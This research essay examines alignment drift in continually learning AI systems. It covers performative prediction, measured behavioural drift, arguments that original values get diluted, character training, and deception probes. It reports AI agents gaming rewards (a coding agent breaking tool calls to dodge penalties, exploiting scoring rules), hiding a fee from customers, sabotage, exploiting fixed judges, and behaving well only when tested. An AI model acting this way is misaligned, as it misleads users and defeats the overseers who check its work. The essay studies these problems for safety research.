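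Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers best preserved old abilities in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, but it can also amplify a bad habit, even if the users never change. Training can reward a shortcut only when the model takes it, so it reinforces a shortcut twice as often when it appears in 2% of answers as when it appears in 1%. A rewarded shortcut therefore spreads faster until it is common, then slows because few answers are left to change.

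Agents running on fixed models can still change their positions when they interact. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) assigned agents opposing views on a disputed policy and measured their positions over repeated rounds. Five of the six models also went through 20 rounds without hearing from other agents, and every agent kept its assigned side. When the agents discussed the policy, the result depended on the model. Agents running on GPT-4.1 stayed in separate camps, those on Claude Sonnet 5 partly did, and those on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did not. Changing one's mind in a discussion can be sensible, so leaving an assigned side isn't necessarily a failure. But testing each agent alone would not have revealed these differences between models.

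### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when a model that affects its own data will stop changing. They write θ for the model's weights and D(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use. Each retraining finds the weights that give the lowest average loss, ℓ, on the data produced by the previous version:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ(t))

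A model is stable in this sense if it is already the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

One of their examples, in which predicting an event makes it more likely, fits the drift equation exactly. The event's probability is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the model's forecast exceeds 0.5. If the model first forecasts 0.5, the event happens 70% of the time, so after retraining the model forecasts 0.7. That raises the true probability to 0.74, and later rounds raise it to 0.748 and 0.7496. The forecast settles at 0.75, where it matches the true probability. In the drift equation, x is the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5, and a and b are both 0.2.

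For the general case, Perdomo and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The data do not react too strongly to the model. If two models' weights are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε·d. The difference is in earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is smooth. A small change in the weights or the data changes the gradient by at most β times as much.
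- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, γ.

Under these assumptions, each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, which is an upper limit on the size of a. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, whichever model it started from. For example, if β is twice γ, retraining is certain to converge when ε is below 0.5.

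Perdomo and colleagues also show that if any one of these conditions fails, repeated retraining may never settle on a stable model. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 whenever it predicts less. The model's prediction alternates forever between 0 and 1 as it is retrained.

"Performative Prediction" also proves a similar result for taking one gradient step on each new set of data, which is closer to how a live product learns. This result requires a tighter limit on ε, which measures how strongly the data react to the model. If β and γ are both 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, ε must be below about 0.43, compared with 1 for full retraining. With a large enough sample in each round, the model ends up close to the stable point and, with high probability, stays there.

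Neural networks generally break the third assumption, because very different weights can produce identical answers, so the loss is not a single bowl. The guarantee therefore does not apply to language models, although retraining one may still converge.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, recovered a convergence guarantee by assuming that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, a condition that ordinary squared error meets even for a neural network. If the data respond weakly enough to the predictions, retraining converges to a stable set of predictions, or at least to a small region around one. They tested this in a setting where people revise some features of their case after a rejection, much as users edit a post that an automatic filter has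 blocked.

The new guarantee requires a stronger limit on how the data change. Two versions of the model must produce the same kinds of data, only in different proportions. A spam filter might meet this condition, but an agent that learns a new skill and starts taking on tasks it never had before would not. Both theorems also concern models that predict outcomes, while Composer learns from rewards for its actions.

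Even a guaranteed stable point may be a bad one. In the forecasting example, a forecast of about 0.83 would give a lower average error than the stable 0.75, because it makes the event more predictable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where the only stable model is the worst one available. Stability is also defined by the loss the developer chose rather than by honesty, so the broadband agent that hid its setup fee could be stable.

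### Drift in 15 kinds of behaviour

These theorems cannot determine how large a, b and σ are in a language model. Elcock, Shen and colleagues made the broadest measurements of drift in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (July 2026). They trained four small chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on either mathematics or programming. Before and after training, they measured 15 kinds of behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness, flattery, stereotyping, willingness to accept correction and desire for power.

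Researchers compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These rewards come from an automatic check, such as running a program on a set of tests.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, ranging from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 clearly shifted beyond a five-point margin, 32 stayed within it, and 10 were too uncertain to classify. Scores improved almost as often as they declined (28 against 30). Safety and controllability, which includes willingness to accept correction, changed most.

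Reinforcement learning changed the scores by only 1.5 points on average, and 47 of the 60 stayed within the margin. All three clear shifts were in Llama-3.1-8B, which became better at resisting attempts to get around its refusals and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but also made up more facts. Shenfeld and colleagues' finding about forgetting therefore seems to extend to many kinds of alignment.

Elcock and colleagues also repeated the supervised training on two of the models with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. Without the penalty, the average change on a more detailed set of 112 results was 4.7 points. A weak penalty of 0.05 reduced it only to 4.3, but a penalty of 0.5 reduced it to 2.3 and cut the number of clear shifts from 32 to 13. This supports the suspicion that the KL penalty in Bach and colleagues' experiments was too weak to protect refusals. The penalty limits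 good changes as well as bad ones, so it also removed some improvements.

In the drift equation, such a penalty lowers a, because it gets stronger the further the model has moved. But Elcock and colleagues measured the models' total drift at the end of training, and a smaller total doesn't prove that drift had stopped growing.

### Reading the checkpoints over time

Elcock and colleagues also tested checkpoints saved during training, which is more useful for distinguishing the four kinds of drift. Under supervised fine-tuning, the behaviours that changed the most usually kept moving further from their starting points. When Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics, its score for following instructions had fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint they tested and by 11.8 at the last. Some other behaviours, including flattery, got worse early on and then partly recovered.

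The models' internal representations moved further from the original throughout training, even while behaviour recovered. The recovery therefore doesn't show that a restoring force was at work. Someone who tracked only the behaviour scores would wrongly conclude that drift had levelled off.

The learning rate schedule also makes the levelling off hard to interpret. In the supervised runs, the learning rate rose briefly and then declined towards the end, as is common in training. Drift would slow under that schedule even if nothing pulled the model back. A product that never stops learning can't let its learning rate decline to zero. The reinforcement learning runs used a constant rate, so their stability is better evidence of how a live system would behave.

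The comparison between the two methods has weaknesses too. The learning rate for reinforcement learning was a quarter of the supervised rate in mathematics and half in programming. Reinforcement learning also included a small KL penalty and took 150 to 200 optimiser steps, compared with 351 to 420 for supervised training. Some of the gap between 5.0 and 1.5 points probably comes from these differences in setup. Each combination of model, method and task had a single run, so the results do not show how much of the drift was due to chance.

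Both methods also used a fixed set of problems, and nothing a model did in one step could change which problems it met later or how strictly the checker marked its answers. The experiments could therefore detect a steady push, but they left out users' reactions, which are one of the most likely causes of compounding in a live product.

### Reports that drift settles or speeds up

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) presents the most direct evidence that drift levels off, although the evidence comes from conversations with fixed models. In one task, a model had to write exactly three formal bullet points while a user made increasingly conflicting requests, such as adding personal anecdotes. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline and had to keep to their assigned goals. At each turn, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs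 and those of GPT-4.1, the reference model.

The divergence moved up and down within a limited range but did not keep growing. Dongre and colleagues then estimated how each turn's change depended on the current divergence, and found that high divergence tended to fall, which corresponds to an a below 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated resting level was 20.4, or 17.6 with reminders of the model's goal. Reminders usually lowered the divergence at once, though it sometimes rose again later.

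This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the conversations lasted only eight to ten turns. In a series that short, random wandering or measurement error can also make high values tend to fall. The resting level partly reflects ordinary differences between the two models, since Llama would differ from GPT-4.1 even if it never drifted. A reminder works on a fixed model because its training is intact, but a system that learns by updating its weights may lose its tendency to respond to reminders.

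*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports the opposite pattern, with drift speeding up. Rath simulated groups of agents doing office work and scored their stability from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions at the start and by 0.19 per 50 after 300 interactions. The decline was roughly linear for the first 300 interactions, so a shorter study would have suggested that drift happens at a constant rate. No weights changed in the simulation. The results illustrate what accelerating drift could look like, but they are not evidence that real agents behave this way.

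The claim that behaviour diverges significantly after about 1,000 interactions should carry no weight as a timescale for drift. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, attributes it to simulations in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, which Chu says models drift as a random diffusion. That paper contains no diffusion model, no simulation and no such figure.

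*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* contains a theorem about text memory. If each summary of an agent's notes adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T summaries may be as large as T × ε. If the system checks its notes against an unaltered record after every N summaries, the error stays below about N × ε plus whatever the check fails to correct. With an error of 0.001 per summary, the total could reach 10 after 10,000 summaries, but a check after every 100 would keep it near 0.1. The paper illustrates the problem with a user who likes mildly spicy food. After repeated rewriting, the notes describe someone who loves very spicy food, and the agent recommends ghost pepper wings.

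The theorem assumes that the check works and that someone has kept a correct record. A company can keep a log of what a customer said, but it has no such record of what honest behaviour would be in every new situation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar assumption about oversight. In its model, alignment, measured from 0 to 1, settles at T/(T + d), where T is the effort people put into checking and d is the pressure to drift. If T is three times d, alignment settles at 0.75, and if nobody checks, it decays exponentially towards zero. Drift levels off in this model because the equation assumes that oversight corrects a fixed share of whatever misalignment exists, and it is disputed whether real oversight can do that.

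### Which kind of drift the evidence supports

The evidence best fits a steady drift in one direction over a few hundred updates on fixed data, with the size of the drift depending on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning clearly shifts some behaviours, while reinforcement learning with reliable rewards shifts most of them so little that the change is hard to distinguish from noise. Elcock and colleagues found no general acceleration with either method, so their experiments don't directly support the claim that drift compounds.

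Extending these results to thousands of updates would be a mistake, because Elcock and colleagues' measurements are compatible with three different patterns of growth. If the average change of 1.5 points after 150 to 200 steps came from a steady push, it would reach 8 to 10 points after 1,000 steps. If it came from random wandering, it would reach 3 to 4 points, and if *a* had been well below 1, it would hardly grow.

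The equation assumes that change happens in small, smooth steps, so it does not account for jumps. For example, Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent was stable for 50 rounds and collapsed by round 60, and emergent misalignment can spread from one narrow task to many unrelated questions. A system with an a below 1 in ordinary use could therefore still change abruptly when it encounters the wrong data.

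Chu's survey of 116 papers on agent security found no benchmark that measures threats that build up across sessions. But a company with a live product could measure *a* directly by training a deliberate change, such as a stronger tendency to flatter, into one copy of its system and leaving another copy alone. Each copy would then serve and learn from its own users. If the change begins at 0.5 on the scale used above, the gap between the copies after 100 rounds should be about 0.18 if *a* is 0.99, and about 1.35 if *a* is 1.01. Chance alone would typically separate the copies by about 0.14 if σ is 0.01, so the change has to be fairly large for one pair of copies to give a clear answer. With rounds as short as Composer's, the experiment would take three weeks.

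## Whether long learning dilutes the original values, and whether repeated training can restore them

The experiments on drift covered a few hundred updates, which added little to what the models had already learned. Steven Byrnes considers a system that keeps learning until its original training is a small part of the total. He argues that the good behaviour language models pick up from human text would gradually disappear, leaving a system that ruthlessly pursues some objective. One commenter replied that developers could prevent this by repeating character training as the system learns.

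### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes made the argument in February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) and the discussion under it. He sees only two practical ways for an AI to do impressive things. It can imitate skilled people, or it can search for whatever actions will achieve its goals, which he calls consequentialism. He thinks today's language models get almost all their abilities from imitation, and that they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate aren't.

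To show the limits of imitation, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they could make the kind of progress humanity has made since 30,000 BC, inventing new fields and then further fields that build on them, with no help from outside. He calls this open-ended continual learning. His argument has four premises:

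- The models would have to keep updating their weights, because a context window cannot hold centuries of unfamiliar, interlocking ideas.
- The updates would never stop, so new material would eventually make up nearly all the data the models had learned from.
- Something has to select which new ideas to keep. If the models kept whatever seemed right, their errors would compound, so the selection needs a ground truth, which in effect becomes an objective to maximise.
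- After enough of these updates, "all the niceness of pretraining gets diluted away" and the objective takes over.

Byrnes doubts that language models can learn this way, and expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI. His argument about dilution describes what would happen if he is wrong about language models. His doubt looks weaker now than it did in February, since Patel later said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems. But solving a problem that people have already stated is easier than building a series of new fields without human help, so the sealed box remains untested.

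The argument does not apply to a system that learns a customer's preferences or a company's procedures, because such a system needs neither endless updates nor new sciences.

### How quickly new data could outweigh the old

Suppose a model originally trained on P tokens and now learns from r new tokens a day. After t days, the new data's share of the total is:

share = rt / (P + rt)

The table shows this share for a model that started with 20 trillion tokens. In the first case, one system learns from 1 billion tokens a day. In the second, 1,000 instances each learn from 1 billion tokens a day and pool the results.

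| Time | One system | 1,000 instances pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 year | 1.8% | 95% |
| 10 years | 15% | 99.5% |

The single system would need about 55 years to reach half. Composer would be in between. If Cursor collected 5 billion tokens each round, it would match 20 trillion tokens in about two years and three months.

However, a dataset's share of the total is a poor measure of its influence, partly because the order of training matters. In the earlier one-weight example, the best value was 5 for the old data and 0 for the new data. If a developer mixed the single system's first year of new data into the original 20 trillion tokens and trained on the mixture, the weight would settle at about 4.91. But a learning system usually trains on the new data alone. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.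 After ten steps the weight has fallen from 5 to 0.54, regardless of how many tokens were used in the original training.

New data can also have less influence than their share of the training data suggests. A language model has billions of weights, and text about plumbing may barely affect the ones that matter for honesty. A model learns little from text it already predicts well, because the gradient is close to zero. Cursor reduces billions of tokens of conversation to a much smaller amount of feedback when it trains Composer.

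Experiments have found both strong and weak effects of further training. Bach and colleagues weakened models' refusals by training on only 3,000 harmless examples, while the reinforcement learning that Tsatsos examined hardly changed a model's internal activity. Byrnes is right that new data will eventually dominate if learning never stops, but whether the original values fade depends on how strongly the new updates push against them.

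### Which training persists

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied how the size of a dataset affects how well a model retains what it learned from it. They treat the model as a compression program, because a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Their theorem concerns a model trained on a very large pretraining dataset and a much smaller alignment dataset, then on a little data of another kind. The new data worsen the model's fit to both earlier datasets, but the fit to the alignment data worsens faster, roughly in proportion to how much smaller that dataset is. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring much further. If pretraining used 20 trillion tokens and alignment 20 billion, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 1,000 times faster, up to a constant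 factor.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers behaved better at first, but deteriorated faster and ended up worse after the unsafe training. The decline then slowed, which they attribute to the models being close to their pretrained state. The initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

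In another experiment, they saved three Llama models at several stages of fine-tuning. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers produced a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different training text, so part of the gap may have arisen only because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

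These results suggest that what a model learns in pretraining is hard to displace, which is evidence against rapid dilution. But the character that developers add afterwards is much more fragile, and a model that returns to its pretrained state won't necessarily behave well, because a pretrained model can imitate many kinds of writer, including cruel and dishonest ones.

The theorem does not cover the long run, because it assumes that the new data are tiny compared with the alignment data. A system that learned from 1 billion tokens a day would match an alignment dataset of 20 billion tokens in 20 days, and 1,000 such systems pooling their data would match it in under half an hour. If models kept favouring the largest dataset, the new data would eventually outweigh the alignment data, as Byrnes fears, but the theorem does not establish this. It also treats all the data as one collection,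 so it leaves out the effect of training order shown in the one-weight example.

### Whether a ground truth makes a system ruthless

Byrnes's third premise is plausible, since a system that keeps every idea it likes will accumulate mistakes. The harder question is whether an objective that corrects those mistakes must also make the system ruthless. Byrnes argues that algorithms built to maximise an objective are ruthless by default and will, for example, treat a rule against lying as a rule against getting caught.

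Composer's deliberately broken tool calls, which spared it a penalty for failing, are a small example. Jackson and colleagues describe another, in which a model splits code into artificially small functions to satisfy a complexity measure. They also expect users to set longer tasks and come back only every few hours to judge the complete outcome. That would be closer to the kind of objective Byrnes has in mind, because it would reward a good result with less attention to how the agent achieved it.

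People are the obvious counterexample, since they pursue goals for years and most are not ruthless. Levoso, commenting on Byrnes's post, suggested that a language model that had learned something like human social instincts by imitation might use them to guide its later learning. Levoso was presenting the optimists' case, but personally thought developers would probably produce a ruthless system by accident unless they were very skilled or very lucky.

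Byrnes accepts that social instincts restrain people, but thinks nobody yet knows how to give an AI the equivalent. Learning over a career doesn't change the genes behind these instincts, and every child starts with a fresh set, whereas a model's learning changes the same weights that store its character. Developers could imitate human generations by regularly going back to the original checkpoint and passing on only written knowledge, but Byrnes thinks text can't convey enough of what the model has learned.

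The danger also depends on the objective and on what the system can do to achieve it. Byrnes is happy for ruthless AIs to play chess or design chips. A system that learns mathematics from an automatic proof checker has a reliable ground truth, and it threatens nobody if it can raise its score only by producing valid proofs. The argument is stronger for another of Byrnes's examples, an AI that founds and runs companies for years, because it could often make more money by deceiving people.

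### The proposal to keep training character

Another commenter, who was planning a series of posts on continual learning, agreed that open-ended learning would probably require weight updates, but thought it more than 50% likely that human-level AI based on language models would stay nice if developers gave it a good character at the start and maintained that character with further training and prompting. The commenter was less confident about superintelligence.

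The main proposal was to mix character training into the learning process, so that its share of the data never approaches zero. If the 1,000 pooling instances had received character training only once, on 1 billion tokens, it would make up about 0.0003% of all their data after a year. If developers devoted 1% of the new data to character training, its share would stay near 1% as long as the system ran. A share of the data is still not the same as influence, but repeated training would at least keep pushing against whatever the instances were learning from their work.

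The commenter also expected a system's existing values to guide what it learns. People interpret events in light of their values, and they often notice when success at one goal has damaged something else they care about. They also learn from any observation that surprises them, and this kind of learning is neither imitation nor the pursuit of an objective. Byrnes replied that surprises correct a person's beliefs about the world but do not determine what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

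There is a little evidence that a model's values can filter its experience. In Das and colleagues' experiments, some agents recognized the misaligned notes they had inherited as suspicious, but more often the notes kept their effect.

### Byrnes's reply about human text

Byrnes called the idea of mixing in character training interesting but doubted that it would work for long. He asked readers to imagine an internet on which everyone who promises to be honest immediately lies. A model trained on that text, and then trained to describe itself as honest, would learn to lie. Character training works on today's models because they have learned from human writing how honest people behave. The further the weights move from their pretrained state, the less reason we have to expect the same training to have the same effect.

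How far Byrnes's objection applies depends on the training method. *A List of Research Directions in Character Training* describes a two-stage method. First, a stronger "teacher" model reads a written constitution, and the developers train the student model to prefer the teacher's kind of answer. Then the student trains on its own reflections about the constitution, and on ten-turn conversations about it between two copies of a model. The objection applies most clearly to the second stage, where a student whose values had drifted would generate its own training data. In the first stage, a fixed teacher would still understand honesty as it did before, although it might not recognise dishonesty in a field that the student had invented.

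Developers could also replay ordinary human text, so that the student does not lose the connection between promising honesty and being honest. If they added one token of human text for every ten new tokens, human text would never fall below about 9% of the total. But Ji and colleagues' results suggest that strengthening pretraining without strengthening character might speed a model's return to its pretrained behaviour.

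Over short periods, the evidence favours the commenter. After one round of fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made Llama-3.3-70B misaligned, researchers could still make it more honest by strengthening the original model's honesty direction, so it had kept a usable representation of honesty. But Byrnes is worried about the equivalent of centuries of learning, which this experiment didn't test.

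### Who checks the system

The commenter also suggested making self-checks part of the learning objective, so that the system would regularly verify that it was still acting in character. But the checker changes along with the system, so it may approve a long series of small declines, like a release test that compares each version only with the last.

A saved copy of the original model would avoid this problem, since its standards cannot change. Byrnes considers reinforcement learning from AI feedback with a fixed model as the judge, and argues that if the training is powerful, the system will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, much as users find prompts that get around a chatbot's refusals. Byrnes adds that if developers keep each correction small to prevent this, the corrections will eventually be too weak to bring back a system that has drifted far.

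The first half of the dilemma has good support, because Composer exploited its scoring rules more than once. But Cursor's engineers noticed and rewrote the rules, so Composer's judge was not really fixed. A commenter on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes going further and letting the overseer learn alongside the agent, so that it could correct biases the agent had begun to exploit. This would keep the judge from becoming outdated, but developers would then have to make sure the overseer's own values did not drift.

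Whether repeated training can restore the original values depends on which model the developers use as the reference for a KL penalty. If they use the current, drifted version, each correction can move the system only slightly, as Byrnes says. If they use the original checkpoint, the penalty pulls harder as the system moves away from it. Elcock and colleagues used the original checkpoint, and a strong penalty roughly halved the change in behaviour.

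A penalty that strong also limits what a system can learn. A company may accept that limit in an office assistant, but Byrnes's argument concerns a system that invents new fields. Nobody knows whether such a system could stay close to its original outputs on questions of honesty while moving far from them on everything else.

### Experiments on lifelong alignment

Researchers on lifelong alignment try to teach a model a series of preferences without erasing the earlier ones. So far, they have tested only short series. They tested an early method, CPPO, on one dataset split into two parts, and its successor, COPR, on three datasets. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the series to six, training Qwen-2.5-7B in turn on following instructions, answering questions as people do, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness.

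LifeAlign protects earlier training in three ways. Developers keep some examples from earlier tasks and mix them into later training. They also give less weight to examples the model has already learned well, multiplying each example's loss by (1 − p)², where p measures how strongly the model prefers the better answer. An example's weight is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.9. Finally, they compare each round's change in the model's weights with the changes from earlier rounds and halve the part that lies in the same directions, so that new training interferes less with earlier training.

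The table shows the scores, out of 100, that a language model gave the answers. The middle column shows the average change in score on the first five tasks, from the end of training on each task to the end of the whole series.

| Method | Change in earlier tasks | Final average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| Replay of earlier examples | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| Penalty for changing important weights | −11.8 | 46.2 |
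| New learning in separate directions (O-LoRA) | −18.3 | 48.7 |
| CPPO | −10.2 | 46.1 |
| LifeAlign | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All six tasks at once | not applicable | 57.0 |

LifeAlign matched a model trained on all the tasks at once, and it also came out ahead when Li and colleagues reversed the task order. Most of the protection came from adjusting the weight changes. Replay with only this step left performance on earlier tasks almost unchanged, while with replay and only the new loss it fell by 4.5 points. Results varied on other models, with Llama-3.1-8B gaining 2.1 points on earlier tasks and Mistral-7B losing 1.7.

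O-LoRA's results show why relying on one benchmark is risky. It forgot more than any other method here, but it was among the best at preserving refusals when Bach and colleagues taught models four ordinary subjects.

The experiment shows that a model can learn several preferences in sequence without losing the earlier ones. That supports the commenter's view that alignment training can be repeated, but it doesn't test Byrnes's main worry, because all six tasks taught some form of good behaviour and none rewarded the model for abandoning it. The tasks also overlapped. Harmlessness was the third task and safety the fifth, so training on safety may have refreshed what the model had learned about harmlessness.

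LifeAlign's store of old examples has a fixed size, and when it is full, the newest examples replace the oldest. After enough rounds, it would contain no examples from the original alignment training unless developers permanently reserved space for them.

### Character training between live updates

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* applies the commenter's idea to a product and suggests that companies could give a learning system a small amount of character training every day before releasing the updated version. It compares this to Cursor's live training of Composer, but only the schedule is similar, since Jackson and colleagues describe no character training. At Composer's pace, a daily session would come after about five rounds of learning from users.

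The post proposes this but gives no results. It also notes that a method that teaches a system new skills well may not correct its values equally well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026, although fine-tuning a model on examples of a personality produces a more robust character than prompting. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* calls for methods that would make a model's character much harder to override, even by fine-tuning its weights directly. More training of the usual kind may not be enough, since in Ji and colleagues' experiments the models trained on the largest number of safe examples deteriorated fastest.

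Whether daily sessions would work depends on how much drift builds up between them. Suppose each day's work adds 0.01 to a system's drift, on a scale where character training stops working at 1, and each night's session removes 10% of the total. The drift settles at 0.09. Suppose instead that Byrnes is right and the sessions become less effective as the system drifts, removing 10% of the drift when it is near zero, 5% at 0.5 and nothing at 1. The drift still settles, at about 0.10.

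If each day's work adds 0.03 instead, training sessions of constant strength hold the drift at 0.27. If the sessions weaken, the drift keeps growing and passes 1 after about 100 days, though two sessions a day would hold it at about 0.17. A company could therefore record what proportion of the drift each session removes, and train more often if that proportion starts to fall.

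## The argument that methods carry over even where findings do not

Defenders of fixed-model research accept that findings may go out of date within weeks, but they expect the same methods to work on the changed system. For example, a company can record how much drift each training session removes only if its measurements still work on a system that has drifted. The argument holds only if developers can rerun a method, the method still measures or changes what its designers intended, and each repetition is quick and cheap enough to keep up with the system.

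Deception probes are a good example to follow through all three conditions, because companies have reason to want them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared how well probes and a monitor using the language model Kimi K3 detected sabotage by AI agents. With both set to a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe on each agent caught more of the steps after sabotage began than the monitor did. On the largest Qwen agent, the probe's lead was 25 to 28 percentage points.

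### Refitting the probe

A deception probe fitted to a model's first checkpoint may miss lies it used to detect after the model has learned for a month. Researchers can then use the same method to fit a new probe to the changed model. When Duan refitted probes in 42 cases after model updates, the typical new probe recovered 98% of the lost accuracy. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a harder test, in which researchers trained models against the probes that monitored them. A probe refitted from scratch after each update still found the harmful signal, although the signal's direction had turned by up to about 90 degrees.

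Duan did not test a deception probe, which is harder to refit. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, so the probe's labels can go out of date as those beliefs change. By contrast, a developer can reuse old examples of harmful requests, because a request for a bomb recipe stays harmful however much the model changes.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found a similar difference when they moved probes between six models without using new labels. They matched the models' internal activity on 600 neutral sentences and used the match to convert each probe. Probes for properties of the input, such as whether a prompt was unsafe, kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance accuracy. Another probe predicted whether a model would abandon its answer to agree with the user. Its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 (0.5 is chance), partly because different models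 gave in to the user on different prompts. The loss should be smaller between a checkpoint and its successor, which have much more in common than two companies' models, but it could grow as the system keeps learning.

Fresh labels would solve this problem, at a price. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how a probe's error, defined as 1 − AUC, falls as the number of labels, D, grows:

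error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀ / (D + D₀)

The floor is the lowest error the probe can reach on that model, and D₀ is the number of labels needed to bring the error halfway from chance to the floor. For telling true statements from false ones, D₀ was 8,200 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but only 240 in one with 72 billion. The larger model's floor was about 0.06, so its probe would reach an AUC of about 0.72 with 240 labels, 0.90 with 2,400 and 0.94 with 24,000.

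If Cursor refitted such a probe with 2,400 new labels after every five-hour round of Composer's training, it would need about 4.2 million labels a year. Detecting sabotage may take many more labels per probe, since the probes in *Telling FIBS* were still improving at 153,000 examples. But people wouldn't have to write every label. In one of that paper's experiments, the researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question to find out what it believed, then pressured it to change its answer. A developer could repeat this procedure on each new checkpoint, so the labels would reflect the current model's beliefs.

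### Whether the new probe still measures deception

A refitted probe can pass its checks and still measure the wrong thing. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models to play a game in which they saw a secret number, 0 or 1, and had to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the secret number and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those conversations could be measuring either one.

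In a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals every time, probes fitted only to its honest conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so they ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards. Probes fitted to both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1. The model still represented the truth, but fitting probes to honest examples alone was not enough to find it.

Jayabahu also kept one model's weights fixed and varied its instructions. Under one set of instructions, a refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while an older, unchanged probe had 0.986 on the same conversations. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies. A developer who refits a probe every week and sees its readings change therefore cannot tell whether the change comes from the model or the probe. Running the old probe alongside the new one would help to show which.

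The game was very simple, and the secret number was in the prompt. Real deception is harder to label, so the same mistake should be easier to make. Jayabahu also cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards reduced the average AUC of probes on unfamiliar material to 0.376. The training did not reward the models for evading the probes. The ambiguity in Jayabahu's game may not explain this result, but coding products use the same kind of training.

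A system that learns during behavioural testing may learn to pass the tests. A company can prevent this by testing a copy and then deleting it, so that the live system never learns from the test. But if the company releases only versions that pass, it will also release any version that has learned elsewhere to recognise tests and behave well during them. Asking the model to explain its reasoning may not reveal this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, later training did more to strengthen a model's internal signal that it was being tested than to strengthen the link between that signal and what the model wrote. Bakman and colleagues proved that no test of a model's answers can certify how it will behave after its next update.

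### Repeating experiments on new kinds of AI

Methods other than probes could carry over too. Even if the first very dangerous AIs are not language models, researchers could repeat much of today's alignment research on them, as long as people can give them tasks and train them. Tests for deception or dangerous abilities need only a system's inputs and outputs, as does automated auditing software such as Petri. Researchers could also rebuild their model organisms, for example by training a hidden goal into the new system to see whether auditors find it, or by rewarding the system on tasks where cheating is easy to see whether it starts misbehaving elsewhere. AI coding assistants could do much of the work of adapting the experiments. The results might differ from those for language models, but the questions and experimental designs would still be useful.

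Interpretability is less certain to carry over, though sparse autoencoders could work on any general AI. They rely on only a few of a model's features being active at once, and no single task requires everything an AI knows. Different AIs may also develop similar concepts because they learn about the same world. If so, researchers could translate an unfamiliar system's activity into concepts they have already identified in language models. Alpman and Altun's results support this possibility more strongly for properties of a prompt than for a model's own behaviour.

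Some methods depend on particular features of language models. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) points out that monitoring a model's written reasoning will not work on a system that does not use natural language, and that current interpretability techniques may not suit other architectures. A test may also run properly on a new system but no longer predict anything. For example, a questionnaire that identifies language models that flatter users could be useless for a system that generalises differently. A flaw that researchers train into the new system may not resemble the flaws it would develop by itself. Both problems would be worse if the system were better at noticing tests.

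A learning system built from a language model is an easier case, because it starts out as almost exactly the kind of model researchers designed their tests for. They then have some time to check whether the tests still predict its behaviour, by comparing test results with what it does in real use.

### Using today's models to oversee later ones

Alignment research can also carry over indirectly, through the models it produces. Language models are likely to help build, train and oversee the systems that replace them. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* counts this as a reason for optimism. A company could have its original checkpoint write new test scenarios, label examples for probes, and read the records of what a learning system has done. This would greatly reduce the human time needed for all three jobs, making frequent testing much more practical.

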